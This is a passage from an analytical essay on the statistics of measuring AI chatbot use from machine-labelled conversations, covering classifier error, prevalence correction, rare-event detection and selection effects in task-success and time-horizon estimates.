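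The model's higher scores in the first three rows don't show that it outperforms the humans, because one column measures agreement between annotators and the other measures the model's agreement with the most common of three annotators' labels. That majority label is more reliable than any one person's label, so it is easier to agree with. Suppose that work and non-work messages are equally common, and that each annotator is right with probability $a$, independently of the others. The kappa between two annotators is then $(2a-1)^2$, and a value of 0.66 implies that each is right about 91% of the time. The majority of three would be right about 97.5% of the time, and a fourth person of the same ability would have a kappa of about 0.77 with it. The model's 0.83 is slightly higher, but 0.77 is well within its margin of error. On this evidence, the work classifier is about as good as another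 human annotator.

The classifiers' errors are also systematic. The topic classifier mostly confuses Seeking Information with Practical Guidance. Compared with the annotators, it assigns too few messages to Seeking Information, Technical Help and Self-Expression, and too many to Practical Guidance, Multimedia and Other. The intent classifier labels slightly too many messages as Doing. Chatterji and colleagues point out that misclassification therefore probably doesn't explain their finding that Asking is more common than Doing.

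Interaction quality is the weakest label. The researchers compared it with users' thumbs ratings. In conversations with a thumbs-up, the classifier chose Good 9.5 times as often as Bad, but in those with a thumbs-down it chose the two about equally often. The label therefore reflects satisfaction to some extent but misses many dissatisfied users. This weakens the evidence for the study's finding that the ratio of Good to Bad interactions rose from about three to more than four.

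Even the better scores come from small samples of people who used a free research chatbot, mostly before the period that the ChatGPT study covers. The human labels were also not fully independent of models, because the researchers gave annotators a model-written, one-sentence summary of the earlier messages to save them from reading long conversations. If a summary misrepresented what the user meant, the annotators could have repeated the mistake.

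### How labels go wrong

Some errors begin in the summary. One WildChat user asked for a caption about why small businesses should use video marketing, and Clio summarized the request as being about digital marketing. This hardly affects a count of broad topics. Omissions in long conversations with several subjects are more serious, because Clio's summaries sometimes left out requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. A user who makes nine ordinary requests and one dubious one may therefore appear to have made only the dubious one.

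Classifiers can also misread tone. If the tenant replied "Wonderful, so I get to buy him new paint", a classifier for user satisfaction could label her as satisfied. Tamkin and colleagues list sarcasm, slang and recent news among the things Clio may misread, but they give no error rate for any of them.

A classifier can mislabel a conversation that has more than one purpose, even if it interprets the text correctly. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella redefined Expressing as sharing emotions, statements or reflections, and added an Other category for whatever remained. When one of them labelled 194 conversations by hand, only 35% of the conversations that the classifier had labelled Expressing got the same label. The classifier did find 78% of the conversations labelled Expressing by hand. Many of its mistakes involved people who described a personal situation and then asked for something. A woman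 who explains her symptoms and asks what a new medicine does is both expressing a worry and asking a question, but the scheme allows only one label per conversation.

Allowing several labels would help. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (2025) does so, and its first author labelled 1,247 user turns by hand and found that the scheme covered all of them. With several labels, shares no longer add up to 100%, which makes a simple chart of "what people use AI for" impossible, though a chart that showed the overlap would probably be more accurate.

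Broad category names also hide variety. In Clio's published examples, one WildChat user asks for concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real", and another asks how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model. Both fall under the top-level category "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", so readers could learn little from that category's growth.

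A label can also measure something related to, but different from, what its name describes. Anthropic's safety classifiers often flagged Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics as harmful. They also often flagged requests for help with CVs, which contain the kind of personal details that appear in attempts to track people. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, a label for whether the assistant had completed the user's task mostly reflected whether there was a concrete task to complete.

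Anthropic found the Dungeons & Dragons errors by using Clio to compare its safety classifiers' scores with Claude's ratings of how concerning each conversation was. The two correlated at 0.71 across groups of conversations, and disagreements between them indicated likely mistakes. This check is useful and takes little effort, but it can't find a mistake that both models make. The same limit applies when a model grades answers from a related model. If both have learned the same false rule about deposits, the grader will mark the bad advice given to the tenant as correct. Using models from different companies reduces this risk, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had a Claude model review the group names that an OpenAI model had drafted. But companies train on much of the same public text, so their models are still likely to share some errors.

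### How a new prompt or model can create a trend

A constant labelling error may barely affect a comparison between months, but a change in the labelling method can distort it. Suppose that 10% of messages lie on the border between Seeking Information and Practical Guidance. The old model assigns 30% of them to Seeking Information, and its replacement assigns 70%. Seeking Information's share of all messages then rises by four percentage points on the day of the switch, even though users' behaviour hasn't changed. By comparison, information-seeking gained only 3.5 points in OpenAI's Signals data between July 2024 and September 2026.

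Research on language models as annotators suggests that such shifts are a real risk. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that both the choice of model and the wording of the prompt affected how common a concept appeared, and that the usual accuracy scores did not reveal the bias. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) argues that models that disagree err in different patterns, so a study's statistical estimates depend on which model did the labelling. Models can also err in different directions. According to *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), some are too lenient, which would make online content look safer than it is, and others lean towards neutral labels, which would make public opinion look less polarised. A researcher who switched models halfway through a project could reverse the conclusion without noticing.

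Small changes to a prompt may affect a model's labels more in some languages than in others. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) reports that labels for Bangla text were highly sensitive to minor changes in the instructions. Clio's test covered 15 languages but not Bangla, so the narrow range of scores across those languages is weak evidence of how Clio would perform in Bangla.

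These findings also complicate the reuse of published prompts. A validation result applies only to the combination of prompt, model and kind of conversation that was tested, so changing any of the three calls for at least a small new check. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) adopted classifier prompts from earlier work and did no new manual validation because the earlier researchers had already validated them.

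Comparing periods takes even more care when the categories come from the data. Clio can show how a group grows within a single run, because it sorts every conversation in the run into the same set of groups. A new run on new data produces different groups, and Claude names them with some randomness, so two groups with similar names in different runs may cover different conversations. To compare two periods, the analyst should group the conversations from both in a single run or assign them all to one fixed set of groups.

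With fixed categories, the simplest safeguard is to relabel a sample of old messages whenever the labeling prompt or model changes. If the category shares for earlier months change too, the analyst can measure the effect of the new labeling and correct for it.

Even when the classifier stays the same, a change in how people write can look like a change in purpose, and relabelling doesn't correct this. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of Expressing conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points between a user's first three active months and last three. They suggest that users may have learned that personal context gets them better answers, or that newer models encourage them to share more of it. In either case, people could be making the same requests as before with more personal context. A classifier that often mistakes such requests for Expressing would then record a large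 change in purpose. Someone would have to read and label conversations from both periods to find out how much of the rise is real.

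## How labelling errors and rare events affect measured rates

When a behaviour is rare, as serious misbehaviour usually is, a classifier can label about 99.9% of conversations correctly and still be wrong about most of the ones it flags. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked in their replay study, the most common appeared in only about 0.3% of GPT-5.4's turns.

### How false flags inflate a rare behaviour

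*Prevalence* is the share of conversations in which careful human readers would say the behaviour occurs. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of those conversations that the classifier flags. *Specificity* (Sp) is the share of the other conversations that it does not flag.

Suppose the behaviour occurs in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. A million conversations then divide like this:

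| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour occurred | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Behaviour did not occur | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,899 | 998,101 | 1,000,000 |

The measured rate is about 1.9 per 1,000, almost twice the true rate, and only 47% of the flags are correct. If specificity falls to 99.8%, false positives double and the measured rate rises by 53%, to 2.9 per 1,000, even though behaviour hasn't changed. Real changes also look smaller than they are. If the behaviour became half as common while specificity stayed at 99.9%, the measured rate would fall by only 24%. Readers therefore need to know the grader's specificity before they interpret a rate for a rare harm, such as the disempowerment that *Who's in Charge?* measures.

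*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate each day what share of views goes to posts that break a given rule. False flags inflate the measured rate of a rare violation, so staff treat a sudden rise as suspect. Before accepting that the rise is real, they rerun the labelling on the same posts, and experts review the posts that influence the estimate most.

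For common behaviours, the missed cases matter more. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a classifier overstates the rate when prevalence is below

$$\frac{1-Sp}{(1-Sp)+(1-Se)}$$

and understates it above that point. In the example above, the two errors cancel at a prevalence of about 1%. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, measured a rate of 26.1% and corrected it to 26.5%. It attributes the small difference to its classifier's specificity of 94.2%. A better explanation is that, with a sensitivity of 82.5%, the errors cancel at about 25%, which happens to be close to the true rate. If only 1 add-on in 1,000 had a flaw, the same classifier would report 5.9%.

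### Correcting the measured rate

If $p$ is the true prevalence and $q$ is the measured rate, then true flags and false flags add up to

$$q = Se\,p + (1-Sp)(1-p).$$

Solving for $p$ gives the correction

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1},$$

which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. In the example, $(0.001899 + 0.999 - 1)/(0.9 + 0.999 - 1) = 0.000899/0.899$, which gives the true rate of 1 per 1,000.

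The correction works this well only if the error rates are right. If specificity falls to 99.8% but the analyst still enters 99.9%, the corrected rate becomes 2.1 per 1,000. The corrected chart then shows the behaviour doubling, while the raw chart shows a rise of about 50%. If specificity instead improves to 100%, the formula gives a negative number of cases.

Measuring specificity precisely enough takes a lot of reading. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

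$$\frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + p^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of machine-labelled conversations, and people have also labelled $m_0$ conversations without the behaviour and $m_1$ with it. With a million machine labels, 10,000 hand-labelled non-cases and 100 hand-labelled cases, the 95% interval in the example still runs from about 0.3 to 1.7 per 1,000. About 97% of the variance comes from specificity.

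*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, warns that when only about one report in 1,000 is a real case, the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is nearly perfect. It therefore applies the correction only to reports selected by a first search, about 78% of which are real cases. The correction is stable for those reports, but it can't recover cases the first search missed.

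A very low measured rate limits how many false flags there can be. In Williams and colleagues' data, the grader for evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) flagged 2.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 turns, so its specificity on that traffic must have been at least about 99.998%. But the rate doesn't show how many of the flags were right, and all of them could have been wrong.

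### Clio's comparison with safety classifiers

Specificity is an average over every kind of harmless conversation, so a classifier may do well on recipes and badly on fantasy games. Tamkin and colleagues found such unevenness in the comparison described earlier between Claude's ratings and Anthropic's safety classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each of 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from two weeks in autumn 2024 a concern score from 1 (harmless) to 5. Across groups of conversations, the average score correlated at 0.71 with the share that the classifiers had flagged.

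The most useful results came from the groups where the two disagreed. Besides the CVs and Dungeons & Dragons statistics, the classifiers wrongly flagged questions about choosing profile pictures and programming questions related to security. They also often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, which break Anthropic's rules just as the originals do. They flagged only 60% of conversations in a group where users asked for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group of "unconstrained" role-play with sensitive themes.

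The 60% would be a sensitivity only if every conversation in that group broke the rules. The researchers treated Claude's concern scores as correct, based on a check of 200 conversations in which human and model scores had a rank correlation of 0.84. That shows that people and Claude put conversations in a similar order, but not that the scores were at the right level, since a model that scored everything too low could produce the same order. The 0.71 is a correlation between group averages, which can be high even when the classifier and the score often disagree about individual conversations. Calculating sensitivity and specificity would require people to label individual conversations.

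### Error rates measured on other data

Because a classifier's errors concentrate in certain topics, its specificity can change when the mix of topics changes, even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags half of all Dungeons & Dragons conversations and 0.05% of other harmless ones. If the game accounts for 0.1% of harmless traffic, specificity is about 99.9%. If a new edition of the game raises that share to 0.3%, specificity falls to about 99.8%, and the measured rate of harmful conversations rises by half, as in the earlier example. An analyst who corrects the new figure with last year's error rates will wrongly report that the true rate has doubled.

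Lee and colleagues say their correction still works when the new data differ from the data used to measure the error rates. This is true under their conditions. If a behaviour becomes more common and the classifier's mistakes depend only on whether the behaviour occurred, sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In the Dungeons & Dragons example, the classifier's mistakes also depend on the topic, so that condition isn't met.

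A grader's error rates can also differ between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models grade two small models' answers to questions with known answers. He scored each grader by $Se + Sp - 1$, which is 0 for a grader no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on the first model's answers and 0.09 on the second's. When Fiedler corrected both models' results with the same error rates, one comparison ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. In his simulations, a large enough gap in grader quality made the corrected comparison worse than the raw one. A company that uses one grader to compare its old and new assistants runs the same risk unless it checks the grader separately on each assistant's replies.

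Even careful studies sometimes apply error rates measured on one kind of data to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used error rates from 164 labelled pairs to correct its results for 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers. None of the labelled pairs compared two human reviewers, and the study calls its assumption that the rates carry over to such pairs "plausible but untested".

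### Correcting machine labels with a small random sample

Analysts can avoid borrowed error rates by having people label a random sample of the same conversations. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) set out a general method for combining such a sample with a much larger machine-labelled one. For a simple rate, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \bar g + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - g_i),$$

where $\bar g$ is the machine's rate in the large sample, and $y_i$ and $g_i$ are the human and machine labels (1 or 0) for the $n$ conversations that people checked.

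Suppose the machine flags 12% of a million conversations. People check a random 1,000 of them and find the behaviour in 97, while the machine flagged 118 of the same 1,000. The machine's rate in the sample is therefore 2.1 percentage points too high, and subtracting this from 12% gives a corrected rate of 9.9%. Any bias in the machine's labels affects both the 12% and the 2.1 points, so the subtraction cancels it out.

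Adding the machine labels also makes the estimate more precise than using the 1,000 human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version of the estimate that multiplies the machine labels by a number $\lambda$, so that analysts can rely less on a poor classifier. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), machine labels reduce the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about $R^2$, the share of the variation in human labels that the machine labels explain. If 88 of the 97 true cases were among the machine's 118 flags, $R^2$ would be about 0.64, and roughly 360 hand-checked conversations combined with machine labels would give the same precision as 1,000 hand-checked conversations alone.

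This remedy requires someone to read users' conversations, and privacy rules limit who may do that. The ChatGPT study respected those limits by running its check on 149 WildChat messages, but error rates measured on WildChat may not apply to the messages the study analysed. The sample was also far too small to measure a high specificity. If all 149 messages had been harmless, a classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages would have had about a 5% chance of making no mistakes. At Anthropic, a small number of authorised staff may read conversations for limited purposes, such as enforcing its rules, and the check of concern scores covered 200 conversations. If a behaviour occurs in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, a random sample of 200 has an 18% chance of containing at least one case.

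### Over-sampling likely cases

Analysts can measure rare behaviours more efficiently by checking likely cases more often and then giving them less weight. Each checked conversation counts as $1/\pi$ conversations in the estimate, where $\pi$ was its probability of being checked.

In the table above, an analyst could check 500 of the 1,899 flagged conversations and 500 of the unflagged ones. Each checked conversation would then represent about 4 conversations if flagged and about 2,000 if unflagged. The flagged sample would give a good estimate of the 900 true cases among the flags. The unflagged sample would probably contain none of the 100 missed cases, a result compatible with as many as 6,000 missed cases. If it contained one, the estimate would rise by about 2,000.

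A risk score helps identify the unflagged conversations that look most suspicious. Pinterest samples posts this way, using scores from its safety models, and has a language model label them. Dobi and colleagues report that this raised the share of real violations in their samples by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. Every post keeps some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for posts that could never be chosen.

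Sampling that favours high risk scores too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues sampled posts in proportion to views times the risk score, and the confidence interval was about 46% narrower than with views alone. When they raised the score to the fourth power, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few sampled posts that had been unlikely to be chosen received very large weights.

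Williams and colleagues suggest over-sampling for rare AI failures too. Their example is a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of a million conversations has about a 10% chance ($1 - e^{-0.1}$) of including one. At ChatGPT's July 2025 volume of 18 billion messages a week, and assuming ten messages per conversation, the same failure would have happened about 180 times a week.

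### What an empty result shows

Suppose analysts examine $n$ conversations and find no cases. The largest prevalence that would still give this result 5% of the time satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an audit finds no cases in a million messages, the rate is probably below 3 per million, the 95% upper bound. At ChatGPT's volume in July 2025, that could still be up to 54,000 cases a week. An audit that needs several examples to recognise a pattern has a higher limit, about 0.003% of turns in Williams and colleagues' study.

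The bound also assumes that analysts recognise every case. If they use a classifier with sensitivity $Se$, the bound becomes $3/(n\,Se)$, so a sensitivity of 20% makes it five times as high. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that graded conversations with agents handling real transactions. The model caught about a fifth of the kinds of defect, and on one dataset it reported a defect rate of zero. The paper concludes that such a zero sets no limit on the true rate unless people check some conversations independently.

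Finding no cases of a failure is stronger evidence that an assistant doesn't have it when the search was more likely to detect it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that an assistant has the one-in-10-million failure. Searching a million conversations with a perfect grader and finding nothing lowers that chance to about 47.5%. Searching 30 million and finding nothing lowers it to about 5%. The result applies only to the kind of traffic searched. If a million conversations come from only 50,000 people, and the failure depends on habits that few users have, the sample is closer to 50,000 independent observations than to a million.

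Clio is especially likely to miss a single grave event. Claude sees only 50 random summaries from a group when naming it, so if a group of 1,000 chemistry questions includes one request for help with an attack, there is a 5% chance that Claude sees it. Even then, Claude is instructed to describe what most of the summaries have in common. An average concern score would also hide the request, because 999 conversations scored 1 and one scored 5 average 1.004. In their own investigations, Anthropic's safety staff keep the small groups that Clio normally discards, but a single event can still end up in a large group.

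Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. To find a single event, a provider has to score each conversation separately. If one such event occurs in 10 million conversations, a classifier with 99.9% specificity will also produce about 10,000 false flags that someone has to review.

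## What task success in real use says about capability

Catastrophic failures are so rare that a classifier's false flags can outnumber them. Successful tasks are common and therefore easier to count. Anthropic and METR have both used them to study what AI models can do in practice. In such studies, the classifier's error rate matters less than who chose the tasks and whether a reader can tell from a transcript that a task succeeded.

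Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report is the fullest attempt to measure task success in real use. It draws on one million Claude.ai conversations and one million API records from 13 to 20 November 2025. Claude read each one and answered a fixed set of questions, including how long a person would need to do the task without AI and whether Claude had completed it successfully.

The duration question is a slightly modified version of one in an earlier study, Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). That study's prompt asks Claude to estimate how many hours the assistant's work would take a capable professional who already has the skills, background information and tools. Claude writes a few sentences of reasoning and then gives a number. For success, Anthropic found that answers to a simple question agreed with human ratings better than answers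 to a detailed one.

By these measures, the average task on Claude.ai would take a person 3.1 hours, and Claude succeeded at 67% of tasks. Tasks in the API records were shorter, averaging 1.7 hours, but Claude succeeded at only 49% of them. On Claude.ai, 61% of software requests succeeded, and 78% of requests for help with everyday personal matters did.

Anthropic then grouped the conversations by O*NET task, kept the tasks with at least 100 conversations, and compared each task's success rate with the estimated time a person would need to do it. In the API records, the success rate fell from around 60% for tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more. On Claude.ai, it fell much more slowly as tasks got longer.

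### Three time horizons for similar models

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. METR measures horizons by giving models a fixed set of tasks.

Anthropic got comparable figures by finding where its own trend lines cross 50%. In a shorter article about the January report, Anthropic (2026) compares them with METR's result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the sampled conversations.

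| | METR's tests | API records | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the tasks | METR | Mostly businesses | Mostly consumers |
| What counts as one attempt | A whole task | One prompt and one reply | A whole conversation |
| Source of the human duration | Skilled people's time | Claude's estimate | Claude's estimate |
| Length at which half the attempts succeed | About 2 hours | About 3.5 hours | About 19 hours, by extrapolation |

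On METR's tests, Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of about five hours, compared with two hours for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's two figures for roughly the same model differ by a larger factor, so most of that difference must come from something other than the model.

Anthropic's estimate of the task length at which success on Claude.ai falls to 50% depends partly on curve fitting, because Anthropic had to extend a straight line beyond its data to reach that point. A curve that bends downward after eight hours might fit the observed tasks just as well and cross 50% at a much shorter task length.

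The 3.5 hours also depends on how the data are weighted. The chart counts O*NET tasks rather than API records, so a rare task presumably has as much influence as fixing software errors, which accounts for one in ten records. If every record counted equally, the regression line would pass through 49% success at 1.7 hours, because such a line always passes through the average of its data. Since the line slopes downward, it would cross 50% before 1.7 hours, putting the API horizon below METR's two hours, unless the rare tasks that the chart leaves out change the averages a lot.

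### When users choose the tasks

METR chooses which tasks a model attempts in its tests, whereas users choose the tasks in the logs and tend to bring ones they expect to work. Suppose a model can do 30 of 100 tasks that would each take a person ten hours. Users have some idea which ones, so they bring 25 of those 30 and only 15 of the other 70. The log then contains 40 ten-hour tasks, 25 of them successful, which is a success rate of 62.5%. An analyst who estimated the model's time horizon from this log would put it above ten hours, although the model fails at 70% of ten-hour tasks.

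More generally, let $c$ be the share of tasks that the model can do, and let $a$ and $b$ be the chances that users bring a task it can do and a task it can't. The success rate in the log, $s$, then satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{a}{b}.$$

In the example, users are about 3.9 times as likely to bring a task that the model can do, which multiplies the odds of success in the log by about 3.9. The log provides $s$ but not $a/b$, because a task that nobody brings leaves no record. A logged success rate of 62.5% could therefore reflect a true rate of 62.5%, if users choose tasks regardless of whether the model can do them, or about 14%, if they are ten times as likely to bring a task it can do.

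Selection can also hide how much success declines as tasks get longer. Users are probably more selective about long tasks, because explaining a ten-hour job to a model takes much more effort than asking a quick question. Suppose the same model can do 65 of 100 one-hour tasks and users bring all of them. The logged success rate then falls from 65% at one hour to 62.5% at ten hours, while the model's real success rate falls from 65% to 30%. This may partly explain why the Claude.ai line is so flat. Anthropic lists the effort of setting up a problem as one influence on which tasks users bring.

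A better model also won't necessarily have a higher success rate. If a new model can do 50 of the 100 ten-hour tasks, users may become bolder and bring 45 that it can do and 35 that it can't. Success then drops from 62.5% to about 56%, even though the model has improved a great deal. Anthropic warns that users may give new models harder versions of the same tasks, so its chart may not show improvement.

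Selection can also make a model look worse. In the January data, countries where people write more sophisticated prompts had lower success rates, and Anthropic suggests that educated populations may attempt harder tasks. Someone who does the easy parts of her job herself and asks Claude only about the parts she can't do will have a lower success rate than someone who hands over everything. The size and even the direction of the selection effect can therefore vary between groups of users.

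### Splitting tasks and correcting errors

Users also help by correcting mistakes during a task. Suppose a job has ten steps, the model gets each step right 90% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the job. If the steps are independent, the model working alone completes the job about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). If a user checks each step and asks for one retry when something is wrong, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole job about 90% of the time. The model is equally good in both cases, but the higher success rate requires a user who can recognise the mistakes.

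Anthropic says this kind of collaboration may explain the slow decline on Claude.ai. The amount of collaboration depends on the product as well as the task. In Anthropic's June 2026 data, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

The API records don't isolate the model's unaided ability either. Each holds one prompt and one reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange, so Claude's rating of a reply as a success or failure may not match the outcome of the whole job after later requests. API customers also pick tasks that suit automation.

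Abandoned tasks may distort the durations too. The prompt Anthropic published in 2025 covers the tasks the assistant did rather than the ones the user wanted. If a user requests a ten-hour job and gives up after Claude has produced half an hour's worth of work, Claude could reasonably record a half-hour task that failed. The failure would then count against short tasks, and the success rate on long tasks would look higher than it was.

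### How good the duration estimates are

Anthropic's 2025 study tested Claude's time estimates in two ways. It first varied the wording of the question, for example by asking about an "employee with appropriate skills" instead of a skilled professional. On 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share, estimates from different wordings correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale. The estimates are therefore stable across wordings, though they could still be wrong.

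The second test used 1,000 tasks from open-source software projects, for which developers had recorded estimated and actual times in JIRA, a tool for tracking work. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering from shortest to longest. The developers' estimates scored 0.50. Claude's result is respectable because it had only each task's title and description, while the developers knew the code. The gap was wider for the correlation between the logarithms of the estimated and actual times, which was 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the developers. Giving Claude ten examples with their actual times raised that correlation slightly, to 0.48, but lowered the rank correlation to 0.39.

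Random errors matter less in the January chart because it averages at least 100 conversations for each O*NET task, but averaging doesn't remove systematic errors. In the JIRA test, Claude overestimated how long short tasks took and underestimated long ones, so its estimates covered a narrower range than the real times. It also tended to overestimate overall. The first error would make a long horizon look shorter and the second would make it look longer, and nobody knows which is larger outside software. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no real-world times to check Claude's estimates for the conversations themselves.

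The same estimates produce Anthropic's figures for time saved. A second prompt asks Claude how many minutes the user spent on the task with its help, and the saving is

$$1 - \frac{\text{time with AI}}{\text{time without AI}}.$$

Across 100,000 Claude.ai conversations, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and Claude estimated a time saving of about 80%. Savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to around 95% for compiling information from reports. Controlled experiments have generally found smaller effects. Anthropic cites results of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and one experiment in which people became slower.

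Work outside the chat could explain much of that difference. A saving of 80% on a 90-minute task means the user spent 18 minutes with Claude. If she then spends half an hour checking and repairing the result in another program, the task takes 48 minutes and the saving falls to 47%. Claude is instructed to include relevant work outside the conversation, but has to guess how long that took.

In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR applied a related method to 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. METR measured time with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message. GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same output. The resulting speed-ups ranged from about 1.5 times for one person to about 13 times for another.

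METR considers these figures a soft upper bound on real productivity gains. People use Claude Code where they expect it to help, so someone who works four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is 2.5 times as productive overall. They also use it for work they would otherwise have skipped. One staff member reviewed eight of their own code contributions and would have left 3.5 of them undone without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated human time. When METR asked several staff how much faster they had worked on particular days, every answer was below the main estimate from the transcripts.

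METR checked GPT-5's duration estimates against 34 human estimates and found a correlation of 0.83 on the logarithmic scale. Comparing this with Claude's 0.46 is misleading, because the JIRA test used recorded times instead of people's estimates. GPT-5 was typically within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough to tell a speed-up of 10 from one of 100, but not a two-hour horizon from one of 3.5 hours.

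### Whether a transcript shows success

The tenant's conversation about her deposit ends with a finished email and a thumbs-up, so a model judging it would almost certainly record a success, even if the legal advice was wrong.

Anthropic checked its Claude-based success classifier against a human researcher's ratings of a small set of Claude.ai transcripts, all from users who had given feedback. For the API, it used internal and artificial examples. The researcher knew no more than Claude about what happened after each conversation, so agreement between the two is evidence that Claude reads transcripts much as a person does. Anthropic claims only "directional accuracy" for its measures, meaning higher scores should generally go with more successful tasks.

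The January report uses success rates to estimate how much of each occupation's working day Claude could successfully handle. Radiologists rank high because Claude had high success rates at interpreting diagnostic images and preparing reports on them. But the person who uploaded a scan may have been a patient or a student, and a fluent interpretation can satisfy either of them even if a radiologist would not sign it. Anthropic also used success rates to revise its economic projection. Its 2025 study had estimated that universal adoption of current AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for a decade. Multiplying each task's time saving by its success rate reduced this estimate to 1.2 points with the Claude.ai data and 1.0 with the API data.

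METR's experience suggests that models tend to overcount successes when they grade transcripts. Its prompt told GPT-5 to record a failure when the agent failed at a task and the user then left, but GPT-5 still tended to record a success when users quit without complaining. It also read each transcript separately, so it missed cases in which a later session undid the work or restarted it. If a programmer fails in two sessions and succeeds in a third, the success rate is one in three, but a model that overcounts may record three successes.

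Slightly lenient grading has a large effect on the horizon, the task length at which success falls to 50%. In Anthropic's API data, success falls from about 60% for tasks of around half an hour to 50% at 3.5 hours, a drop of roughly 3.3 points per hour. If Claude wrongly marked an extra 5 in every 100 tasks as successful, the corrected horizon would be an hour and a half shorter, at about two hours, which is METR's figure. The same error matters more on Claude.ai, where success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. A line from that platform's averages (67% success at 3.1 hours) to 50% at 19 hours falls by about 1.1 points per hour, so correcting the error would shorten the horizon by almost five hours.

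Coding provides better evidence of success than most work, because a session may record that tests passed or that the user saved the code to the project. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses two measures of success for the roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions mentioned earlier. For *judged success*, Claude reads the transcript and decides whether the user accomplished the goal fully, partly or not at all. *Verified success* requires a judgment of full success plus at least one hard signal, such as passing tests, matching code commits or the user's explicit confirmation.

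A report could accurately give very different success rates for the same sessions, depending on which of the two measures it used. Among users whom Claude rated as novices at the task, 77% of sessions were at least partly successful and 15% were verified successes. For users rated intermediate or higher, the figures were 91–92% and 28–33%. The gap between the two measures includes partial successes and work that leaves nothing to verify, such as an explanation of how a program works, so it is not a count of false successes.

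Verification is imperfect because tests can pass when the code does the wrong thing, and user confirmation depends on whether people say that the task succeeded. Managers had the highest rate of verified success among the largest occupational groups, slightly ahead of software workers, but Anthropic suggests this may be because they are more likely to tell Claude when they get what they asked for. Verification also doesn't show whether anyone used the code after the session ended.

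### Why longer-standing users succeed more often

The success rate depends on the person as well as the model. In its February 2026 sample, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. Experienced users bring different tasks, so Anthropic also compared people within the same narrow type of task, such as valuing a particular company. The gap shrank to about 3 points. After Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the purpose and the country, the gap was about 4 points.

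One explanation is that people may learn how to describe a task, which details to include and when to push back. *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, from The Decoder, reports that the experienced users were 8.7 percentage points less likely to just hand Claude an instruction and more often refined the result over several turns.

But early users may have been more skilled from the start, which would be a cohort effect. Many were programmers or other technical people, and comparing them with newer users on the same task doesn't remove differences in ability. Survivorship could also produce a gap, because the sample includes only people who still use Claude. Suppose 100 people sign up, and half succeed 75% of the time and half 60%, for an average of 67.5%. If 30 people from the less successful half give up within six months, the average among those who remain is about 70.7%,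 a rise of about 3 points even though no one has improved.

To separate these explanations, Anthropic would have to follow people from sign-up, including those who leave, and compare each person's early and later attempts at similar tasks with the same model. It expects to distinguish the explanations better as it collects more data. The current evidence makes learning plausible, but I would not put a number on it.

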